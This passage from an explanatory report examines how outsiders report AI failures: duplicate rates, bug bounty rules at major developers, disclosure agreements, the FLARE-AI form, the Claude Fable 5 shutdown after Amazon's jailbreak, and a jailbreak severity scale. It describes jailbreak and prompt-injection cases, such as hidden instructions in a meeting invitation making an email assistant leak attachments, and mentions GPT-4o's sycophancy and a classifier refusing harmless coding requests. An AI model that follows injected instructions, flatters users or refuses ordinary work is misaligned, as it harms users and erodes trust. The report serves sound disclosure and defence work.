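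The rediscovery rate in these studies is the share of flaws that people found more than once, but an outsider wants to know the share of reports that repeat an earlier one. If people report nine flaws once each and a tenth flaw 11 times, the rediscovery rate is 10 per cent, but half of the 20 reports are repeats.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, come closest to comparing insiders with outsiders. They sorted 25,358 security reports about Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox by whether staff or outsiders had sent them. About 15 per cent of the Chromium reports and 21 per cent of the Firefox reports were duplicates. They don't report how many of these duplicates were outside reports of flaws that staff had found first.

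In Chromium and Firefox, staff and outsiders tend to report different flaws. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released. In Firefox, both groups reported the same type of flaw most often, but in different parts of the browser. Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement internal teams. That is probably right, though some of the difference may arise because staff examine the code first. About 79 per cent of outside reports on Chromium concerned versions already in general use, compared with 50 per cent of inside reports. When staff fix a flaw in a development version, most outsiders never have a chance to find it.

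Atefi and colleagues also measured how the chance of rediscovery changes with time. Their fitted curve for Chromium gives an unfixed flaw about a 1 per cent chance of rediscovery on the day after the first report, 0.2 per cent on the tenth day and 0.04 per cent on the hundredth. If every flaw were equally hard to find, as Rescorla assumed, the daily chance should stay roughly level. The steep fall suggests a limited pool of flaws that several people find quickly and a larger number that may stay hidden for a long time. Some of the early repeats may also occur because bug hunters follow one another's work. When a well-known researcher starts finding flaws in a product, others look there too, so their discoveries aren't fully independent.

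### Duplicate reports from people using language models

In 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to describe how people using language models to look for flaws were rediscovering the same ones more quickly. Clemens Lang (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, wrote that several independent groups using these models were reporting the same flaw before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. Lang works on encryption software at Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system. The next day Greg KH (2026), who works on the core of Linux, replied that his project was getting duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to put a fix in place.

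Another member of the list had attributed the duplicates to language models giving similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. Ozment had made much the same point about older software in 2005, listing the use of similar tools as an obvious source of rediscovery. But neither maintainer gave a number or said how common duplicates had been before. If language models simply let more people search, duplicates would rise even if different people's results were no more alike than they used to be.

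Both maintainers were writing about flaws in ordinary code. It seems reasonable to expect something similar with jailbreaks, because two researchers who ask the same public model to write attacks will probably get some of the same ones. The developer may also have used that model, or a close relative, in its own automated testing. An outsider whose tool produced a jailbreak in an afternoon should probably assume that other people have it too. It is less certain that the developer has recorded it, because OpenAI, for example, trains its own attackers, which may search differently.

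### Matching one AI failure to another

Software engineers can usually tell whether two reports describe the same flaw by finding the code responsible. If one change to the code fixes both, they treat the reports as duplicates. Even this takes some judgement, and Ozment warns that Microsoft may sometimes have combined two similar flaws into one. A language model's refusals come from a very large number of weights acting together, not from a single line of code, and retraining to stop one jailbreak may stop a few others but leave many similar ones working.

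Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which covers the year from October 2023, explains why its AI bug bounty did not accept jailbreaks at the time. One reason was that Google pays only the first person to report a flaw and found it hard to write rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Google also said that any model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks. If so, the total in the capture-recapture formula has no meaning until someone sorts the jailbreaks into groups, and that total then depends on how broad the groups are.

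Suppose ten outsiders each send a developer a jailbreak. The wordings differ, but all ten set the forbidden request inside the same sort of fictional story, and staff have already recorded a jailbreak that does this in other words. If only identical wording counts as a repeat, the repeat rate is 0 per cent, and if the same kind of trick counts, it is 100 per cent. If a report counts only when the fix for the recorded jailbreak also stops it, the rate might be 60 per cent. A developer that published a repeat rate would therefore have to publish its matching rule as well. The third rule seems the most useful, because it separates reports that call for more work from those that don't.

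Staff may also fail to recognise a repeat because they can't reproduce it. Google says that even a well-written report with a clear video is sometimes not enough to reproduce a failure, since related models respond differently and the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Some failures may happen about once in a hundred tries. An employee who tries such a prompt 20 times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing the failure, and would need about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance. If the employee gives up early, the company may dismiss a genuine report as mistaken, and then have no record to match when someone else reports the same failure.

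Google's published results don't include the number of repeats. In that first year the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a similar rate to its other bounties. The rest could include repeats, but also reports that were out of scope, impossible to reproduce or wrong.

One good reason to expect more repeats in AI than in conventional software is that AI developers release models with failures they have already measured, as OpenAI did with the cyber jailbreak requests that Astra didn't refuse. If those failures get past the product's other safeguards, outsiders can find them for as long as the model is in use. In conventional software, a fix normally removes the flaw from the current version, so outsiders can repeat an inside finding only between its discovery and the repair. The software rates are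 therefore probably too low for AI if one counts repeats by kind. If one counts exact instances, the rates could be too low or too high, because the same kind of failure can occur with so many different wordings.

### Features that make a repeat more or less likely

Nobody has published a test of such features against a developer's own records. The evidence below is therefore indirect. It comes from conventional software and a few AI cases, and the remaining points are inferences from how developers test.

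The severity of a failure is a poor guide to whether an outside finding will be a repeat. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other firms, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered the most serious flaws in its programmes 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two levels. But Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws in Chromium were the most likely to be rediscovered, followed by low-severity ones. High rewards draw more people to serious flaws, while minor ones may be easier to find, so greater severity could raise or lower the chance of a repeat.

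These features make a repeat more likely:

- The prompt is short and generic. Developers run large fixed sets of prompts, and a request that anyone might type has probably occurred to their staff. This is an inference, though the software evidence that several people find the easiest flaws quickly supports it.
- The technique is already public. There is AI evidence for this, since OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks and variations on them before a release. It applies less to a new combination of public techniques.
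- The model is old. The software evidence is that other people found far more of the private collection over 14 years than in a typical year. Age matters less for a difficult failure.
- Many people use the same tool to search. The Linux maintainers' accounts support this for code, and extending it to jailbreaks is an inference.
- A new kind of attack has just become known. Ozment expected many people to look for the obvious examples in popular products at the same time. He offered this as a likely cause of rediscovery and did not measure it, so it counts as an inference.
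- Ordinary users keep running into the failure. OpenAI's quick discovery of GPT-4o's sycophancy after launch is one AI case.

These features make a repeat less likely:

- The failure involves a new product feature. CAISI's exploit chain against ChatGPT agent, found in the month of the product's launch, is one AI case. The advantage may be brief, because Ozment expected many users to come across a new product's most obvious flaws. An outsider who finds one of those should report it quickly.
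- The failure appears only in a rare language. Critics of AI red teaming say that most of it is in English, which is evidence that developers test other languages less. That outside findings in those languages are more often new is an inference.
- The failure needs a long interaction. Each extra turn multiplies the number of possible conversations, and many automated tests examine only a single answer. This too is an inference, and it is weaker for developers that search their usage logs for conversations that went wrong.
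- Finding the failure takes unusual expertise. Evidence from browsers and from UK AISI's work with OpenAI supports this, though the developer may have hired the same sort of expert.
- The failure happens on somebody else's computers. Several AI cases support this, including Gemini's break-ins at three companies.

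## What happens when an outsider reports a failure?

An outsider who can't tell whether her finding is a repeat can send it to the developer, whose staff can check it against their records. Staff usually try to reproduce the failure, check whether they already have it on file, grade its severity, decide on a fix and reply. Developers publish little about how their staff do this, but their bug bounty rules show roughly what a reporter can expect to hear.

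### From receipt to reply

Suppose the outsider in the earlier invented example, who got an email assistant to leak attachments by sending a meeting invitation, now reports the failure. She will probably get an acknowledgement first. Anthropic promises one within three business days in the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty. This shows that her report arrived, but whoever replied may not have looked at any records yet. The report may also have reached the wrong team. OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety, and OpenAI (2026) says that the two teams sort the safety reports and may move them between the programmes.

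Staff then try to reproduce the failure. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail its staff need to do this. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time. Some threshold makes sense, because staff can't investigate every odd answer, but this one is high. The invitation attack worked in 15.5 per cent of the invented company's own tests, so it wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who tried it on 1,000 customers could expect about 155 leaks. The threshold is also hard to apply. If an attack works half the time, ten attempts have about a 38 per cent chance of producing fewer than five successes, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts its staff make. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, which worked about half the time, could have failed such a test by chance.

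Reporters are most likely to learn that staff already knew about a failure when staff check whether the report is a duplicate. If several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report, provided staff can fully reproduce it, and it pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Under the March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, issues that Google already knows about earn no reward. Under its 2024 terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft typically paid nothing for whole patterns of flaw if it was already looking into a broad remedy, so even a new instance of a known pattern could count as a duplicate.

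A reporter who hears only "duplicate" learns little about whether the developer already knew of the failure. Another outsider may have reported it a day earlier, staff may have found it months ago, or they may be planning a general fix that happens to cover it. Anthropic has been unusually open about a case of the last kind. Claude Code, its coding assistant, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and outsiders have found ways around this. Anthropic says in its bounty rules that staff are working on a broad fix and will probably close further reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. A researcher who reads this knows that Anthropic has already recorded this kind of failure, but the specific bypass she finds could be new to everyone there, even if staff label it a duplicate.

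Severity grades are weaker evidence of what staff knew. Google's 2025 rules graded reports by combining the probability of an attack with its impact, including the number of users at risk. A report that scored high on both could earn up to $13,337, and one that scored low on both earned only a public credit. Google warned that grading could take more than a week because staff had to look into existing defences and work out why anyone would carry out the attack. A low grade could mean that the defences already worked, few people would attempt the attack, or it would do little damage.

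Anthropic promises to confirm valid flaws to the reporter, to fix them as far as feasible, and to do its best to keep the reporter informed. Neither Anthropic nor Google promises in its rules to say whether staff had found the flaw first, and OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty doesn't mention duplicates. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who reported prompt injection problems to xAI in 2024 and answered its questions for several weeks before xAI closed every report as "Informational". That label doesn't show whether staff had already seen the attacks, had accepted the risk, or didn't regard them as flaws.

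A bounty payment can be better evidence than the developer's reply of whether it already knew about a failure. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so a researcher who is paid can be fairly confident that Anthropic had no record of that jailbreak. A refusal is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may also have decided that the jailbreak wasn't universal or the answers weren't detailed enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved the full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions. Winning it would show that no other entrant had submitted such a jailbreak earlier, but OpenAI's own staff might already have found one.

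### What AI companies agree to hear about

Many companies don't give outsiders even this much. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports. They took the companies from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each one's policy using search engines, bounty platforms and a standard contact file that websites can publish. They found 168 policies or contact addresses. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they also used archived pages to track changes up to August 2025. Two of them independently classified the same 100 passages, and their results agreed closely.

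| Group | Companies | Share | Approach to AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explain which AI flaws they accept, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Take reports of flaws in general, with no mention of AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Refuse reports of AI flaws (7 companies) or have no channel at all (96) |

The name of the last group is a little misleading, since nearly all of its members have nowhere to send a report. Piao and colleagues suggest that many may be young companies without formal security processes. A company may also act on AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did when it fixed a prompt injection flaw. The totals also count a start-up and OpenAI equally, which makes large developers look worse than they are. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8 per cent had no reporting channel,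 and 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws.

The policies that mention AI tend to accept reports of failures that resemble ordinary security flaws, though the counts for each type of failure are small. All nine that listed unauthorised access to data accepted it, as did 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection. Only 10 of the 22 that mentioned harmful output accepted it, and the figures were 3 of 11 for jailbreaks and 1 of 7 for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

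The companies' most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight of them, was that the reporter couldn't demonstrate any real impact. Seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, five said staff couldn't reproduce it reliably, and four considered the risk low. GitHub, for instance, accepted one such risk as a compromise between security and ease of use. An outsider who reads that exclusion learns that the company knows about this kind of failure and has decided to accept it, which she would rarely learn by reporting.

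Failures that happen without an attacker get the least attention. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted such problems as reportable flaws. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and misinformation makes news more easily than a quietly fixed software flaw. Still, a user who noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would have struggled to find a bounty that covered it.

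### Channels at the largest developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all added programmes since early 2025, and some of the newer ones cover failures that their older bounties excluded.

| Programme | What it covers | Reward | Confidentiality | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets | Paid | No terms in the announcement | Out of scope |
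| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risk | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Universal ones, with smaller awards for partial success |
| Anthropic public bug bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Paid | No publication before Anthropic's written confirmation | Out of scope, with a separate email address |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Universal ones only |
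| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Publication at a time agreed with Anthropic | In scope |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Up to $30,000 | Time for a fix before publication | Out of scope, with reporting inside the product |

OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 contest into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward. Researchers must apply and sign the agreement before taking part. Anthropic's programme is similar, but it also gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its most advanced public model with the current classifiers. Both programmes concern biology, so someone with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons has no obvious way to get paid for it by either company.

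Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of the six. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's plan to launch the programme and a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks around the time the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure led Anthropic to open up, since its biology programme remains closed although the danger there is at least as great. That seems plausible, given the timing.

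Google announced its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, but the rules from March accepted prompt injections that changed something in a victim's account without the victim noticing. Google's stated reason for the new exclusions concerns content, so SecurityWeek may have meant only prompts that change what a user sees in her own conversation.

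Meta and SpaceXAI both run bounties for conventional security flaws. Meta's excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI's contact details, published under its old name, xAI, give an email address for reporting jailbreaks and prompt injection to its AI safety team but mention no reward. OpenAI, by contrast, could pay for a report of a prompt injection that steals a user's data.

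### Is there a safe way to report a jailbreak?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that there is often no reliable process for handling failures reported by outsiders. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several large developers before release, so he knows well how developers respond, though his organisation might also gain from more outside testing. He finds that results vary even with personal contacts at the companies. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

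A researcher without such contacts can try the public channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tested Google's, which let users give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or file a legal complaint. They received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down and had no way to track it, and the legal form warned that Google might take no action. Neither route had a place to describe a method that works on many requests. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper emailed to SpaceXAI in 2025 drew only an automated reply, even though it went to the right address.

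The claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction is overstated. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has invited anyone to email jailbreaks to its user safety team since at least February 2025, and the company's newer bounty rules give another address for them. OpenAI also had a separate form for model safety problems in 2024, according to its Bugcrowd page. But these routes lack any clear commitment about what happens after a report. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from the scope of its disclosure policy, so its promises to acknowledge reports and not take legal action may not apply to someone who emails a jailbreak.

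The non-disclosure agreements are the more serious problem. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message in its programme. Anthropic's forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even if the company has already fixed it, but Anthropic's general policy encourages researchers to report a shared flaw separately to each affected company. A participant whose jailbreak also works on Gemini may not know whether the agreement or the policy applies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous.

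Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing of publication so that nobody uses a flaw against its customers before it has a fix. Participants in its biology programme also receive a list of dangerous questions and may learn how the classifiers work, and either could help an attacker. Even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed might work on a competitor's model, or work again with a small change. These risks are a good reason to keep the prompts and the harmful answers private, but a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, roughly what kind it was and how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to make roughly this distinction, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

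Less secretive bounties exist. Google requires researchers to give it time to fix a flaw before they publish, but otherwise doesn't try to control what they disclose. It sums up its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic isn't entirely fair, since Google's programme excludes the jailbreaks that would be most dangerous to publish. But Anthropic's cyber programme accepts dangerous jailbreaks without an agreement, so an indefinite ban doesn't seem to be the only workable option.

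Broad agreements also make it harder to tell whether a finding is a repeat. If ten participants have each reported the same trick to OpenAI and none are allowed to mention it, an eleventh researcher can learn about it only by repeating the work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that developers grade jailbreaks by rubrics they don't publish. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide the size of each award. Since companies like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, they have a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric, detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and an appeal to someone independent. Google's table of rewards shows that a company can publish at least an outline of its rubric. A full rubric for biology would need more care, because a precise account of which answers count as most harmful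 could help people who want to do harm.

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounties partly because it is hard to decide when two of them are the same. It has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. It also says that fixing content problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI made a similar argument on its Bugcrowd page in 2024, saying that model safety issues are unlike discrete bugs, which staff can fix directly.

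The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable for a chatbot that swears when someone asks it to, but not for weapons, which endanger other people. The argument that fixes require long-term work is partly right, because retraining a model takes longer than correcting a line of code. But developers can also update the classifiers around a model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes have to take long. OpenAI and Anthropic get around the problem of endless variations by paying only for a jailbreak that works on a fixed set of questions.

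Google's reasons mostly concern payment. A company can decline to pay for jailbreaks and still give each report a reference number, a human reader and an answer. Outsiders who want to know whether staff have already seen a failure would get more from this process than from a reward.

### Proposed remedies and what exists so far

In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors from computer science, security, law and policy proposed changes to the whole process, which Longpre and Appel summarise. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the failure and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the failure is in what a model writes, they would also state how often it occurs for relevant prompts. With that figure, staff trying to reproduce a rare failure would know roughly how many attempts to make.

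Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Without such a promise, a ban on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection in a product's terms of service can discourage people from testing it. Piao and colleagues found some legal protection in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the others. Longpre and Appel also want bounties to cover safety problems as well as security flaws, and a way for people to report anonymously.

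The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, pass them to every affected company and agency, and set the delay before publication. One report could then reach a model's developer, the companies that build products on the model, and competitors whose models share the weakness. The center would also handle requests for more time, so a developer could no longer extend the delay on its own.

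FLARE-AI is a working version of some of these ideas. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. They then consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that people who report failures wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail.

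Their solution is a form with six required fields and up to about 30 in total. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, she gets advice on which authorities to contact and cannot send the material through the form, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Her other answers determine which questions come next. At the end she can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

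Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the affected companies and then publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the center's link with FLARE-AI as a first step towards the independent clearing house they want for jailbreaks. The clearing house would also grade reports and pay for them from a fund that developers contribute to.

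Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by filing flaws they had already found. These trials helped Longpre and colleagues correct confusing terms and add missing options, but couldn't show whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, which they leave to future research. Much depends on whether the recipients respond, since a well-organized report that nobody reads will do no better than Barton-Cooper's email.

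Developers could also tell one another about failures directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among member companies that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they ask for figures on how much the members use it. Private sharing would leave few public traces, so the members could be using the agreement often or not at all.

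As of December 2026, a researcher can report a failure through FLARE-AI, which came out in July, or through the company programmes in the table. Forum members also have their agreement. A dedicated coordination centre for AI was still a proposal in August. The route is reasonably clear for someone reporting a prompt injection against an OpenAI agent or a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. A researcher who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak of Gemini or Grok can send the report to several organisations at once through FLARE-AI, but neither Google nor SpaceXAI has promised to answer it.

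These remedies would do more to get reports to the right people than to reveal what those people already knew. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, so it can't match a new one with an old one. CERT could notice that two outsiders had reported the same flaw, but it has no access to a developer's internal tracker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long fixes take, but they don't ask for the share of jailbreaks that staff had found first. Developers could provide that figure fairly easily by ending each reply to a report with the date their staff first recorded the failure.

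## Does disclosure lead to fixes and help other researchers?

A fix may follow quickly once a report reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI fixed the chain of flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day. But some of those flaws were in ordinary software, which engineers know how to correct. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, and in June 2026 a dispute over one kept a leading model offline for more than two weeks.

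### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners who use it for defensive cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

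The shutdown followed a different finding. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relying on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

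On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

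Anthropic also said it had expected something like this. When it launched Fable 5, it warned that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

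Anthropic had therefore expected the kind of failure. Its statement doesn't say whether anyone there had seen this instance before Amazon did.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that three other models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It called the result a borderline case within its "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

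This defence is fairly strong, but the statement of 12 June mentions only vulnerabilities and leaves out the exploit code. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", not as one of the mostly low-risk activities in the safety margin. Anthropic could reply that code which eight other models can write gives an attacker nothing new. That seems right if Anthropic's tests were sound, but a safeguard can still fail even when attackers gain little.

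Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about the model's restrictions when it first came out.

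When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. A user who tries Amazon's technique may therefore get much the same help from the older model. If Anthropic is right that the technique offered little, blocking it prevented little harm and left programmers with more refusals. The classifier could still be worth having if it stops related techniques that would have given users help Opus 4.8 can't, but Anthropic gives no figures for those techniques.

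The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Officials were by then much friendlier to Anthropic. CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". President Trump, who had earlier called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", now said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "responded very responsibly" (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*).

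Jacobs also points out that Amazon, which reported the flaw, had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. An investor that size would normally lose from a shutdown, which is some reason to think Amazon's concern was sincere.

Other researchers take narrow jailbreaks more seriously than Anthropic did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider them dangerous whenever they involve a high-risk field. Franco (2026), who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models rechecked every apparent success. He concluded that even the most heavily tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This isn't reassuring about the model, but it supports Anthropic's point that nobody can prevent every jailbreak.

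Amazon's finding led to a fix in under three weeks, but most outsiders couldn't expect the same. The government had ordered Anthropic's best public model switched off, so Anthropic had a strong reason to fix whatever the government objected to, even if it thought the problem was minor. A researcher who emails a jailbreak to a company can't apply that kind of pressure.

### A scale for grading jailbreaks

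Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to settle how serious Amazon's finding was. Conventional software has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score. Anthropic then proposed a scale that Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The scale has four criteria, and Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

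| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only on narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
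| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

In the early draft that Anthropic published after the relaunch, the scores on the four criteria add up to a level between 0 ("informational") and 4 ("critical"). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings, or if a single output is serious enough on its own to need a response.

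Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in widely deployed software. The example assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new and would score zero.

On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated level 0 too. Anthropic proposed this rule within weeks of making the same argument about its own product, so some suspicion is fair. The rule is still sensible, because a safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But weak safeguards at Google or SpaceXAI will lower the score of a jailbreak against Claude if assessors treat everything that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 will do once jailbroken as widely available. Both models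 are cheap to jailbreak, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

The discoverability criterion gives outsiders a reason to report failures that the developer may already know about. A jailbreak scores zero on this criterion if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, and it gets the full score once it is public. Suppose staff have recorded a jailbreak that they believe hardly anyone could find. If a stranger then reports finding it in an afternoon, the staff were wrong and the developer should raise the score, even if it pays the stranger nothing because the report is a duplicate.

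The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, released Version 1.0 of a framework for grading AI jailbreaks in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely match those in Anthropic's draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) also compares the framework to CVSS. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the Forum still has to test it on a range of them. Comments are open until 21 December. Nobody yet knows whether two assessors would give the same jailbreak the same score.

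Kumari also reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. That view doesn't fit easily with a single score, because the same jailbreak may do little in a basic chatbot but a lot of damage in an agent that can open a company's customer records.

### Blocking an instance and curing a kind

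Anthropic's 99 per cent figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how the new classifier handles slightly different techniques.

The invented email assistant leaks attachments when a stranger sends a meeting invitation with hidden instructions. Suppose the company trains a filter to spot such instructions in invitations. This stops the reported attack, but the filter may well miss the same instructions if an attacker translates them or puts them in a shared document. If the company instead requires the user's confirmation before any attachment goes to a new address, all these versions fail, because each of them has to send the attachment somewhere. The second fix is much broader, but it doesn't prevent all prompt injection. An attacker who controls an address that the user already writes to could still receive the attachment.

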